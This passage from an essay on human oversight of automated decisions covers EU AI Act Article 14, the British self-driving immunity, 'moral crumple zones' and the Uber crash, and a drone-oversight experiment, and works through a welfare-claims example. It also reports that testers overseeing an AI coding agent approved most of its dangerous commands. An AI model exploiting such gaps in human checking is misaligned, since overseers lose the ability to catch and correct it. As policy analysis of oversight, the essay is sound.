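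The usual reply is that organisations can design and test oversight. Gaube and colleagues propose several layers. One person might correct individual decisions as they happen, while developers look for patterns over weeks and compliance officers check that the organisation follows the law. An analyst who compares 10,000 rejected job applications might detect bias in a program that someone reading only one may have no way to see. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

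Human oversight can also be made easier. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people should have to intervene only occasionally, and that an AI that constantly needs correcting should be replaced or reconfigured. Good controls would let someone temporarily change what the system does without shutting it down. For example, a driver might pause automatic parking while children walk past, then let the car finish.

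This reply shows that oversight could work, but not that requiring it will make it work. Green also wants evidence, so the disagreement is about what to do with a system whose overseers nobody has tested. Green would keep it out of use, while Article 14 might allow it if it had the required features. Testers using Claude Code could read each command, refuse it and interrupt the agent, which covers a good part of the list in Article 14, yet they still approved most of the dangerous commands. Regulators could narrow this gap between having the required features and overseeing effectively by requiring companies to plant errors and publish the share that overseers catch.

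Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test. If governments couldn't point to a human overseer, some would abandon their flawed systems, but others might run them without an overseer.

### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, blaming this person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

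In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, wasn't watching the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, but so were the people who designed a system that depended on one person staying alert for hours.

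The British immunity directly remedies this problem while the car is driving itself. The risk returns at the handover, because someone who was lawfully looking at a screen becomes liable once the time to respond runs out, though the exception for cars that don't cope safely gives them some protection. Article 14 doesn't make individual overseers liable, but an official who could have overridden a bad decision but didn't is easy to blame.

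An experiment in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) suggests that overseers may also blame themselves. In it, 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. When the drone needed help, participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Some could choose among six actions, while for others a support system had narrowed the six to four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, the support system always left the correct action available.

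Participants with only one available action made better decisions than the others, but felt less responsible for a crash. Neither result differed significantly among participants with two, four or six actions. Those with several actions felt more responsible even though none of their choices could have prevented the drone from crashing in the last emergency. Some had also made real mistakes earlier, which may partly explain the feeling.

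The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not whom a court or the public would blame, and nobody faced real consequences. It still exposes a problem for laws that require a person to approve what an AI does. People performed better only when the system left them nothing to decide and they could either accept the correct action or make things worse. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require human oversight in such cases.

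### One program under both tests

Suppose a welfare office receives 100,000 claims a year. A program decides 99,000 of them and passes the hardest 1,000 to staff. Staff get 20% of these hard claims wrong if they decide claims every day, and 60% if they rarely decide any. The table compares two versions of the program with average and careful staff.

| Who decides | Mistakes in 99,000 ordinary claims | Mistakes in 1,000 hard claims | Total mistakes |
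|---|---|---|---|
| Average staff, no AI | 4,950 (5%) | 200 | 5,150 |
| Careful staff, no AI | 2,970 (3%) | 200 | 3,170 |
| Weaker program, staff take the hard claims | 3,960 (4%) | 600 | 4,560 |
| Stronger program, staff take the hard claims | 2,475 (2.5%) | 600 | 3,075 |

The British benchmark applies only to vehicles, but a regulator could apply the same idea to programs that handle claims. The weaker program would fail, because careful staff make fewer mistakes on ordinary claims. But if the office has average staff, rejecting the program under this strict benchmark would lead to 590 more mistakes a year.

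The stronger program would pass, but it makes only 95 fewer mistakes in total than careful staff. If staff got 70% of the hard claims wrong instead of 60%, the total would rise to 3,175 mistakes and that advantage would disappear. A regulator who tested the program only on the claims it decides would miss those extra mistakes. The British aim of better results overall would cover them, but only if somebody measured how well staff handle the claims they receive.

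Article 14 will apply to a program like this in the EU, and neither comparison with staff would decide whether the program passes. The weaker program could pass if it gave clear reasons and staff could easily overrule it, while the stronger one could fail if nobody could interpret its decisions.

Article 14 also covers the 99,000 claims that the program decides on its own, whereas Britain's user-in-charge doesn't have to look for mistakes the car hasn't detected. Suppose staff spend two minutes checking each of the stronger program's decisions and catch 13.6% of its mistakes, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. They would correct 337 mistakes in 3,300 hours, or about one every ten hours. If they wrongly overturned one in every 280 of its correct decisions, they would introduce more mistakes than they corrected.

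The office could instead spend those 3,300 hours on the 1,000 hard claims, which would give staff more than three extra hours for each. If that brought their error rate back down to 20%, it would prevent 400 mistakes, more than checking every decision would.
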